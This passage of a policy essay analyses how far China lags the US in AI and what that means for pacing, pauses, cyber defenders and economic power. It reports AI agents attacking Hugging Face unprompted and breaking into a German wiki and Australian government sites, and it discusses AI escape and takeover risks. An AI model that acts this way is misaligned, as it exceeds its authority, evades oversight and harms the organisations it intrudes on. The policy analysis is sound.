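The lower limit comes from comparing India in November 2025 with Singapore in August. Even if India's score had risen to 1 by November, which is very unlikely for a country ranked 101st of 116, India would still have been below Singapore's August level unless worldwide Claude use per person had grown more than 4.6-fold in three months. India was therefore almost certainly at least three months behind Singapore in November, and at most 32 months behind. The true lag is probably well above three months, but a better estimate would need Anthropic's total number of conversations at each date.

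The table shows the results of Sicherl's formula at different growth rates when the leader uses three times as much AI per person as the follower. The German growth rate is from OpenAI's January report.

| Growth in the leader's use per person | Lag for a threefold gap |
|---|---|
| 300-fold in 18 months, like China's tokens up to June 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Fivefold a year, roughly like ChatGPT use in Germany in 2025 | 8 months |
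| Twofold a year | 19 months |
| 10 percent a year | 11.5 years |
| 2 percent a year | 55 years |

The threefold gap in reasoning tokens reported by OpenAI must be at the short end of this range. Reasoning models date only from September 2024, so no country could have been more than 16 months behind by this measure in January 2026. We can't infer from this limit how hard the gap will be to close.

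A gap of a few months now could become a gap of many years, even if the ratio between two countries' use stays the same. Suppose a leader's use grows fivefold a year until the end of 2028 and then stops growing, while a follower always uses a third as much. The follower is eight months behind at the end of 2028. Ten years later it still uses a third as much, but it is ten years and eight months behind.

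## Which measure matters for safety coordination?

People who want to prevent an AI disaster usually look at the frontier-capability lag rather than at how many people use chatbots, because the most capable models are likely to be the most dangerous and only a few companies can build them. The lag seems to show how long the leading country could slow down, which other countries would have to join it, and how long everyone else has to prepare.

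### Spending a lead on safety

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China. If the two countries were level, he said, both would have strong economic and military reasons to go as fast as possible. A country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. Amodei wanted to widen the American lead through export controls because the alternative, speeding up, leaves less time for caution.

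The lead is now much shorter than two years. If China is seven months behind, six months of safety work would use up nearly all of the lead. If China is three months behind, that work would take twice as long as the lead. Using a quarter of the lead for safety work, as in Amodei's example, would provide only three to eight weeks, or somewhat more if Chinese progress slowed too.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make their models safer. But Amodei also argues, as Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?*, that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. A lead of three to seven months is too short for a delay of one or two years, so either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down as well. Anthropic thinks that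 the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and evasion of the export controls, which would be only just enough for the delay.

However, a 60-day rule doesn't necessarily delay AI by 60 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which companies may not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time such rules would gain. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's estimate for a cap on research compute.

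| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | about a year until an intelligence explosion |

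These rough figures, from the forecasters' own models, suggest that the United States could adopt a waiting period alone and probably keep most or some of its lead, but that a strict cap would put it behind China unless China slowed down too. Larsen and Dean think that even a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

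The lag also limits how long a waiting period can be if only one country adopts it. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. That is longer than any of this year's main estimates of China's lag. If only American companies followed the rule, Chinese researchers might soon be working with better models than American researchers are. The comparison isn't exact, because companies often finish training a model months before they release it.

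### How pacing became a practical question

At the end of July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed it when Axios published *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports nearly 1,400 signatories by mid-September.

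The signatories wrote that no company could risk slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down alone could lose to the others. The same reasoning applies to countries.

In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. If he is right, Chinese models could be able to do the same a few months later.

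His plan had three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Straits Times reported in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk endorsed the essay. President Trump indicated he was not interested. Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice.

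The AI Futures Project had already compared several ways to handle the race with China. The table is based on a summary by the Japanese site Timewell.

| Plan | What happens | Needs China's agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A US–China deal, with checks on both sides, delays superintelligence until 2040 | Yes |
| B | The United States sabotages Chinese AI development to gain time | No |
| C | The United States spends some of its lead on safety | No |
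| D | The United States races at full speed | No |
| S | Countries halt development indefinitely | Yes |

The lag matters most in Plan C, where the lead is all the time available for safety work. Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would deliberately shrink the lag by making all AI research public and having dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier. The project's staff recommend Plan A but give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, compared with 25 to 50 percent for Plan D.

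Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about whether the United States can make AI safe without China. Amodei rejects a pause and, as Lifland reads him, thinks slowing down at home could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal. The United States would resume research only if China were determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

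The disagreement is less about the size of the lead than about how long it takes to make AI safe. A few extra months of lead could be decisive if one year is enough, but if it takes ten, it hardly matters whether China is three months behind or seven.

### Does slowing down give the lead away?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump, who sees AI as a contest that somebody will win. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers also fear losing, because open-weight models are closing the gap. Leicht objects more narrowly that stopping completely and later resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. He finds pacing easier to defend because governments could adjust the speed as they learned more.

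Parrack, who thinks the American advantage in compute makes pacing feasible, adds that pacing may not lose any time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. But a country's lead depends on its best model from any company. Other American companies could keep going while OpenAI stopped, whereas a national slowdown would delay all of them at once.

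Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks that people who talk about a race rarely explain what the countries are racing towards. A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing or adoption without leading in all of them. To Bauschard, a difference in capability matters if it changes what one side can do to the other. For example, a country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and engineers to produce drones.

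In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) also find different leaders in different parts of the AI industry. They rate China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. They rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors, cloud computing and digital services, and the two sides as level in AI models.

This is a good objection to the claim that a small lead in AI would let China dominate democracies militarily, but a weaker one to using the lag for safety. A model that escapes its developer's control could do harm through the internet without any factories, so it matters which countries can build such a model and when.

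### How many countries have to agree?

A country has to join a pause if it could otherwise reach the leader's level before the pause ends. Microsoft's estimates from late 2025 put China and South Korea less than six months behind the United States; France, Britain and Canada seven to eight months behind; and Israel almost twelve. The table shows which countries would catch up if American developers stopped completely, and how many countries, including the United States, would have to take part.

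| Length of pause | Who catches up at full speed | Countries needed | Countries needed if the others move at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Nobody | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | China, South Korea | 3 | 1 |
| 12 months | China, South Korea, France, Britain, Canada, Israel | 7 | 3 |

The number of countries needed rises suddenly. On these figures, the United States could pause for five months by itself, but an eight-month pause would need six countries. The last column also covers the case where the United States slows to half speed while everyone else continues at full speed.

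Whether the shortest pause needs China's agreement depends on which estimate of China's lag is right. If Raschka's figure of 93 days is correct, the two countries would be almost exactly level after three months. But a commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) used Epoch AI's index to match Kimi K3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The pause length at which China's agreement becomes necessary is therefore somewhere between three and seven months. The other countries' dates are less reliable because Microsoft's estimates are a year old.

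Abu Baker argues that a one-month slowdown would need only Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps Google to coordinate. This is much easier than a treaty. As Amodei told ChinaTalk, one law can bind all the companies in a country, but no authority has power over both the United States and China. However, some American companies may need legal permission to coordinate, since competition law could treat an agreement to slow down as a cartel.

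The five other followers are friendly with the United States and mostly depend on American-designed chips, so Washington would have more influence over them than over China. A pause of more than a year could involve countries that have no frontier-level model today. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and try to improve it rather than start from nothing.

The parties would also have to agree before the followers caught up. If the United States began a six-month pause and only then started to negotiate, it might have three months or less to reach a deal with China. The parties would also need a way to check that nobody was cheating, and Singer says the science of verification is still at an early stage.

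### How long do defenders have?

The lag of open-weight models matters even if no government slows down. Altman has said that companies may need to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. For example, software companies need time to find and fix flaws before hackers exploit them. The developer of a closed model can cut off a user who misuses it, but nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

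Estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking skills this year range from four to seven months. Defenders may have more or less time than that, depending on when they get access to a frontier model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic's staff had the model six weeks before the announcement, and the public got a comparable one two months after it.

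If an open-weight model needed seven months from the announcement to match Mythos Preview, the defenders' time would vary as follows:

| When defenders begin | Time before anyone can download the capability |
|---|---|
| First use inside Anthropic | 8.5 months |
| Announcement | 7 months |
| Public release of a comparable model | 5 months |

A developer can give defenders several extra months by warning them early and letting them use the model first. Defenders should plan for the shortest plausible lag rather than the average, because criminals need only one capable open-weight model.

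A slowdown in the United States doesn't necessarily give defenders more time. If an American company is due to reach a dangerous capability in January and an open-weight developer in July, a three-month pause by the American company moves its date to April. Unless the pause also slows the open-weight developer, criminals still get the capability in July, and defenders have three months instead of six to use the American model to find and fix flaws.

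The pause helps defenders if the open-weight developer depends on copying American models, because the July date is then delayed too. Developers could also agree not to publish the parameters of models with dangerous skills. Since Chinese companies make nearly all the leading open-weight models, such an agreement would have to include China from the start, however short the American pause is.

Parrack argues that the United States has enough compute to field several AI defenders for every AI attacker that China fields. That would be a large advantage in a conflict between governments. It would help less against criminals, who can target a small hospital or town council that has no AI defenders.

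### Would China accept second place?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it in second place permanently. An equal slowdown could keep China there. At the frontier's recent pace, an 8-point gap on Epoch AI's index is a lag of about seven months. If both countries agreed to advance at half that pace, the gap would stay at 8 points, but the lag would eventually grow to about 14 months.

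The countries could instead agree to let China catch up, as in Plan A, but the United States would then give up the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety. Salib and Goldstein think that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down. The threat would be stronger if Chinese progress depended heavily on American chips and models.

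Chinese officials have so far rejected the American proposals. The foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real purpose was to curb China's AI development. The commerce ministry also criticised the essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

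They had some reason to be suspicious. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. If those measures slowed China more than pacing slowed the United States, China would fall further behind during an effort that was meant to be joint.

Some Chinese developers share the distrust. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match him at his specialty within six months to a year, but sees no point in holding back, because other companies would develop the same models anyway. He doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the American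 petitioners described.

Singer thinks China's position may change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that only compelling evidence of danger to every country could persuade the United States and China to pause. The lag may affect when such evidence appears. If Chinese models behave like American ones from a few months earlier, Chinese companies could begin to see incidents like those of July 2026 in late 2026 or early 2027. It might take longer, because the American incidents involved unreleased models.

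It is unclear whether a longer American lead would make a deal easier. Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months would help it and others engage with Chinese experts on safety. Bauschard thinks a large lead could make China believe it was running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent.

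Modest cooperation doesn't seem to require a large lead. In September 2026, when China was only months behind, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. Both countries can benefit from a hotline regardless of which is ahead, but a limit on development directly affects their relative positions.

### Where adoption matters for safety

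We can learn little from the frontier-capability lag about what happens after companies release their models. As more people and firms use AI, a faulty system can do harm in more places. Diffusion is therefore a reasonable guide to ordinary accidents, such as an AI system making the same mistake at many banks on the same day.

A country's lag in AI adoption is a poor guide to its risk of harm from agents that escape. Over the summer of 2026, according to Parrack, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, and got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and a parks app in New South Wales. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about such activity. The agents could reach these organisations whether or not the organisations used AI, so a country with few AI users is not necessarily safe.

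Diffusion also determines how many organisations a government has to supervise. Independent evaluators can work inside the few companies that develop frontier models, but not inside every business that uses one. Usage intensity could help regulators decide which businesses to prioritise, because a bank that runs thousands of agents needs more attention than a bakery with one chatbot account.

Dependence on AI makes it harder to switch off. If a widely used model turned out to be dangerous, a government would hesitate longer to shut it down if hospitals and power companies relied on it all day than if people mostly used it for recipes. Heavy investment can have a similar effect. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. The potential losses to investors could make a government reluctant to act, although the figure doesn't measure how many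 services would stop working.

Lifland and colleagues try to avoid much of this cost by limiting research while leaving people free to use existing models. In one of their examples, companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety work, leaving at most 5 percent for anything else. The companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work, so that they couldn't secretly use that work to build more capable models.

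### A separate lag for each danger

An average lag can misstate the lag for the danger a policy is meant to prevent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. Governments could measure a separate lag for each danger, from the date any model first reaches a dangerous level to the date another country's model or an open-weight model does.

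A country that is three months behind in biology and nine months behind in hacking has an average lag of six months. A government that took six months to prepare for both dangers would be three months late for the biological one. Kimi K3 was similarly uneven. It beat the best American models at front-end coding but was far behind them at exploiting software flaws.

The position of the threshold also affects who has to join a pause. If a dangerous level is three months of progress beyond today's frontier and the United States stops now, a country six months behind needs nine months to reach it at its normal speed. That country could stay outside an eight-month pause without reaching that level, even though it would overtake the United States. If the American frontier passed the dangerous level two months ago, the same country needs only four months to reach it.

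Automated AI research should be measured separately because it can change all the other lags. The first country to automate its AI research may speed up so much that a lead of a few months turns into a much larger difference in capability. A lag of a few months in AI's ability to write essays would not have this effect.

Nobody can know a threshold lag until the follower crosses the threshold. If no Chinese model has reached a certain level of hacking skill five months after an American one did, the lag is at least five months, but it could be six or twenty. Each crossing also gives only one measurement. A general index is steadier, which is one reason to use it for routine checks. Lifland and colleagues suggest using an index such as Epoch AI's to adjust limits on compute, with some private tests added to make the index harder to manipulate.

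Passing a test may overstate how dangerous a capability is. Bauschard asks whether the capability works reliably in the real world, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether anyone can deploy it at scale. A Chinese system that could launch an attack on American infrastructure that the United States could not detect or recover from would be a serious threat even if China's best general model were still seven months behind.

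## Which measure matters for economic power?

The frontier-capability lag is a less obvious measure for economic power than for safety. One capable model is enough to carry out a cyberattack, but it adds almost nothing to a country's output until people and firms use it. To assess economic power, some analysts look at how widely a country uses AI, some at who has the best models, and others at how much computing power a country has to run them.

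### Inventing a technology or using it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case for diffusion in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country's rise depends on how broadly it spreads general-purpose technologies across its economy (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund). According to an older theory, a country rises by entering a few new industries first, dominating them and collecting the profits.

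Suppose a technology makes any firm that uses it 20 percent more productive. If the firms that use it produce 10 percent of national output, output rises by 2 percent. If they produce 60 percent, it rises by 12 percent, even if the country did not invent the technology.

Ding thinks skills matter most in determining how far a technology spreads. A country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a new machine to a mine or a bakery, and common standards so that a solution in one firm also works in the next. A few brilliant inventors can't spread a technology by themselves. Ding's book tests this idea on three periods.

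| Period | Country that led | What it spread | What a rival was good at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Britain | Iron machinery | France trained excellent elite engineers |
| 1870–1914 | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | Germany dominated synthetic dyes |
| 1960–2000 | United States | Computers | Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips |

The older theory makes the wrong prediction for Japan. In the late 1980s Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it didn't. Ding argues that this was because American universities trained far more software engineers, so computers spread further through American business.

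But Japan's property and stock market bubble also burst around 1990, and its working-age population began to shrink a few years later. Britain had cheap coal, and the United States had an enormous home market. Three cases are too few to separate these causes from diffusion. Skills and wealth also reinforce each other, so it is hard to say which came first. Comin and his co-authors had the same problem with adoption and income. Ding's claim is fairly modest, however. In a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said that in the book he was not trying to explain everything about Britain's rise, but how technology contributed, if it was the driving force.

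### Does China have a "diffusion deficit"?

Ding applied the argument to China in a 2023 article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power*. People usually judge China by signs of innovation, namely its patents, scientific papers and leading companies. Ding divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and diffusion, and found that China ranked about 14th in the world on average for innovation but about 47th for diffusion. The Soviet Union had a similar imbalance after the Second World War, when its science was strong but its factories were slow to use new methods. The United States had the opposite imbalance in the late nineteenth century.

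Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. In an interview with The Wire China, he argued that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies.

The indicators are now old, and China does well on some measures of diffusion. It has recently installed about half of the world's new industrial robots each year. The available surveys of AI use give Ding some support, since the share of people using AI in 2025 was about one and a half times as high in the United States as in China. But neither country ranks near the top on this measure. If the share of users were all that mattered, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore would be gaining the most relative to their size, though both are too small to become great powers.

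The share of people who use AI also isn't quite what Ding means by diffusion, because it includes people whose use doesn't change how the economy produces anything.

### Forty years from power stations to productivity

Even after firms adopt a technology for production, the gains can take decades to appear. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) studied how this happened with electricity in American factories.

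A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers put a small motor on every machine. Factories could then be single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest.

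That usually required a new factory, and owners had little reason to build one while their steam-powered factories still made money. In 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. In the 1920s, manufacturing productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew about 5 percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of this acceleration.

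If AI follows the same pattern, a lag of a few months at the frontier hardly matters. A country that gets a model seven months late, but whose firms take two years less to reorganise around it, would get the gains 17 months earlier.

David warned against taking the comparison between computers and dynamos too literally, and his warning also applies to AI. A firm can start using a chatbot without altering its building, but it still has to decide which jobs to change, who checks the AI's work and what happens when the AI makes a mistake.

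So far, the productivity data look more like the early years of electricity than like the 1920s. From late 2022 to mid-2025, American output per hour grew by about 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.4 percent from 2015 to 2019. Bick, Blandin and Deming used workers' estimates of the time they saved to calculate that generative AI had raised productivity by up to 1.3 percent in total since ChatGPT came out. This would be about half a percentage point a year, enough to explain much of the acceleration, but workers may overestimate the time they save or spend it on something less useful.

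Data on individual workers are less encouraging. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their working time, but there was no measurable effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do much longer tasks.

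### Could a short lead compound?

The case for the frontier measure is that if AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could become a large one before firms in the rest of the economy have reorganised. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the strongest version of this argument, in which AI soon automates AI research and then compresses perhaps a century of technological progress into a decade.

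When progress compounds, a constant lag in time produces a widening gap in capability. Suppose the leader's progress doubles in speed every year, so that its best model gains 14 points on an index in the first year, 28 in the second and 56 in the third. If the follower goes through the same stages seven months later, it trails by about 8 points at the end of the first year, 16 at the end of the second and 33 at the end of the third.

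The lead in capability compounds even if the time lag stays the same. For the lag to grow too, the leader needs something the follower will still lack seven months later.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that this factor is compute. A company with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds better algorithms. Its models then do more of the research needed to develop their successors. Anthropic expects AI that can transform the economy and society to have arrived by 2028, and it describes two scenarios for that year.

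| | Tighter controls on chips and distillation | No tightening |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | 12–24 months and growing | A few months |
| Adoption | Fast in the democracies | Faster in China |
| Exports | The world economy runs on American AI | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |

In the first scenario, China doesn't match American companies' 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic considers the quality of models more important than adoption, exports or political stability, partly because better models also attract more users. Its most concrete evidence is that the developers of the Firefox browser, with access to the model Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

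But the two scenarios don't isolate the value of better models, because in the first the democracies lead in models, adoption and exports together. In the second, China is still slightly behind at the frontier but gains power by adopting AI faster, which is close to Ding's argument.

The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI's ability to improve itself will not cause a sudden takeoff in the near future. Patel does expect a takeoff, with superintelligence by 2030, but agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models are less productive because they are poor at learning on the job.

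In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposite forecast from Anthropic's. They distinguish three steps: AI methods improve, companies build products with them, and people and institutions slowly change how they work. A sudden improvement in methods would speed up only the first step. Hospitals would still need to test the products, and courts to decide who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did.

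They have since qualified this forecast in a joint statement, published in November 2025 with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research accelerates very quickly. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do essentially everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be one if companies built and deployed it soon, but they still disagreed about how soon that was likely.

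So the main disagreement is whether AI can remove the obstacles David described. Factory owners in 1900 needed engineers and architects who understood electricity, but there were few. An AI system that could redesign a company and then do the work would provide the needed expertise itself. Current models can't do this reliably. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on real tasks from its own work.

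### How many AI workers can a country run?

A country with excellent models may still have too few chips to run them. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that when DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it admitted that a chip shortage kept it from offering the model to most customers. McGuire pointed out that a low price doesn't matter if a company can't serve its customers.

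*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how much work the world's AI chips could do. It starts from expected shipments of a scarce type of memory from 2025 to 2027, calculates how many chips manufacturers could build with it, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run. If those agents used today's best models and never stopped, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a more efficient model such as V4 Pro, the figure would be 8 billion.

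These workers would be very unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China. If the new chips go to the same places, the United States, which has about 100 million human knowledge workers, will have the equivalent of 100 million to 500 million extra full-time workers, and China will have the equivalent of 14 million to 70 million.

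This is a ratio of about seven to one, a little below Parrack's estimate of nine to one. China has four times as many people, so the per-person ratio is about 30 to one. The total matters more for a country's power over others, while the amount per person matters more for its standard of living.

The location of chips isn't a perfect guide to who benefits, however. American data centres serve customers all over the world, and Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Raw compute can also understate the advantage of having the newest chips, because running a model depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew only 2.6-fold.

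There may also be too little work for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if companies used just a fifth of this compute to serve paying customers at current prices, they would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But if the revenues of leading developers keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows much faster, prices will have to fall or chips will stand idle. The country where AI diffuses into more uses might then gain more than the country with more chips.

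### What is a seven-month lead worth?

A country can get more work out of AI by adding chips or by using models that need fewer chips for the same task. Because the number of chips needed for a given task falls quickly, a lead in time is equivalent to having more chips.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

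Suppose the follower can run models only as cheaply as the leader could seven months ago. Each task then costs the follower

13^(7/12) ≈ 4.5

times as much. With the same number of chips, the leader could run 4.5 times as many AI workers. The formula also works in reverse. A compute advantage of R to one is worth

12 × ln(R) / ln(13) months

so an advantage of nine to one is worth about ten months. By this measure, the American advantage in compute is worth more than a seven-month lead in models. If China were seven months ahead instead, but had a ninth of the compute, the United States could still run twice as many AI workers. At present the United States has both advantages, and together they would let it do about 40 times as much AI work as China.

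The result depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall much faster when a capability is new. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 7-month lead | Lead worth as much as nine times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold (two years after a capability appears) | 1.5 times the compute | 2.5 times | 17 months |
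| 5-fold (low estimate) | 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 16 months |
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 3.8 times | 11 months |
| 13-fold (average) | 1.9 times | 4.5 times | 10 months |
| 75-fold (when a capability first appears) | 2.9 times | 12 times | 6 months |

For the newest capabilities, a seven-month lead in models is worth more than having nine times as much compute, but it is worth far less for older capabilities, which make up most of what firms use. A lead in models may therefore matter more in cybersecurity or scientific research than in answering customers' emails.

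The calculation also assumes that the whole fall in cost comes from better models, but some of it comes from cheaper chips, which the compute ratio already counts. Roodman and Bye find that AI gets cheaper about six times as fast as computing does. Removing that sixth (in logarithms) reduces the value of seven months from 4.5 to about 3.5. Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits or larger losses, rather than because a task needs less computing.

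A shakier assumption is that China trails by seven months in cost as well as in capability. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index in January 2026, but K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. If the prices reflected the computing that each model needed, China would have been four times as efficient, and the American advantage in AI workers would have been about two to one instead of 40 to one. But the prices probably don't reflect that, because Chinese governments subsidise AI, as Luong notes, and the two models may use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

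Finally, the exchange rate applies only to work that both countries' models can do. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, and correct answers are easy to recognise, ten independent attempts give it a 65 percent chance of success. If it can never solve the problem, more attempts don't help. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that running many agents together will make AI dramatically more capable. Checking the answers also costs money. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested that the cost of finished work falls much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score, because it includes failed attempts and the pay of the person who approves the result.

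### Who gains when a country uses another's models?

A country can benefit from AI without running its own models on its own chips. Suppose a company in Kenya pays an American developer $10,000 a year for AI work that is worth $50,000 to it. The company is $40,000 better off. If it instead downloads a free Chinese model and rents a server for $3,000 to do the same work, it is $47,000 better off, and the Chinese developer receives nothing.

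In both cases most of the gain goes to the user, as Ding's theory would predict. The example also raises the question of why China supports companies that give their best models away.

Luong argues that open models contribute to two feedback loops. In the first, developers around the world adapt Chinese models, and Chinese companies learn from the results and release better ones. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. In the second, Chinese factories and robots use cheap models and produce data that American developers can't easily get, and Chinese companies use the data to improve their AI. Export controls on chips do little to stop the second loop.

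The two loops have different implications for exports. If a foreign company runs Qwen on its own computers, Alibaba doesn't receive its data, so the first loop works only when foreign developers publish their improvements. The second loop uses factory data that come mainly from within China, so China could keep most of the benefit without giving anything to foreigners.

Exports may still bring China influence and sales of other products. In Anthropic's second scenario, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across the world with models that are cheap and good enough. Free models also make it harder for American companies to charge high prices, and those companies need the income. Luong cites estimates that four large American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers.

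Michael Horowitz, also writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks adoption is the most important part of the competition between the two countries. He argues that second-best models are very valuable if they are cheap and open, particularly in poorer countries that are not choosing among the most expensive American models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, sees less of a threat to American companies, because they are also making each level of performance cheaper. Anthropic adds that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones.

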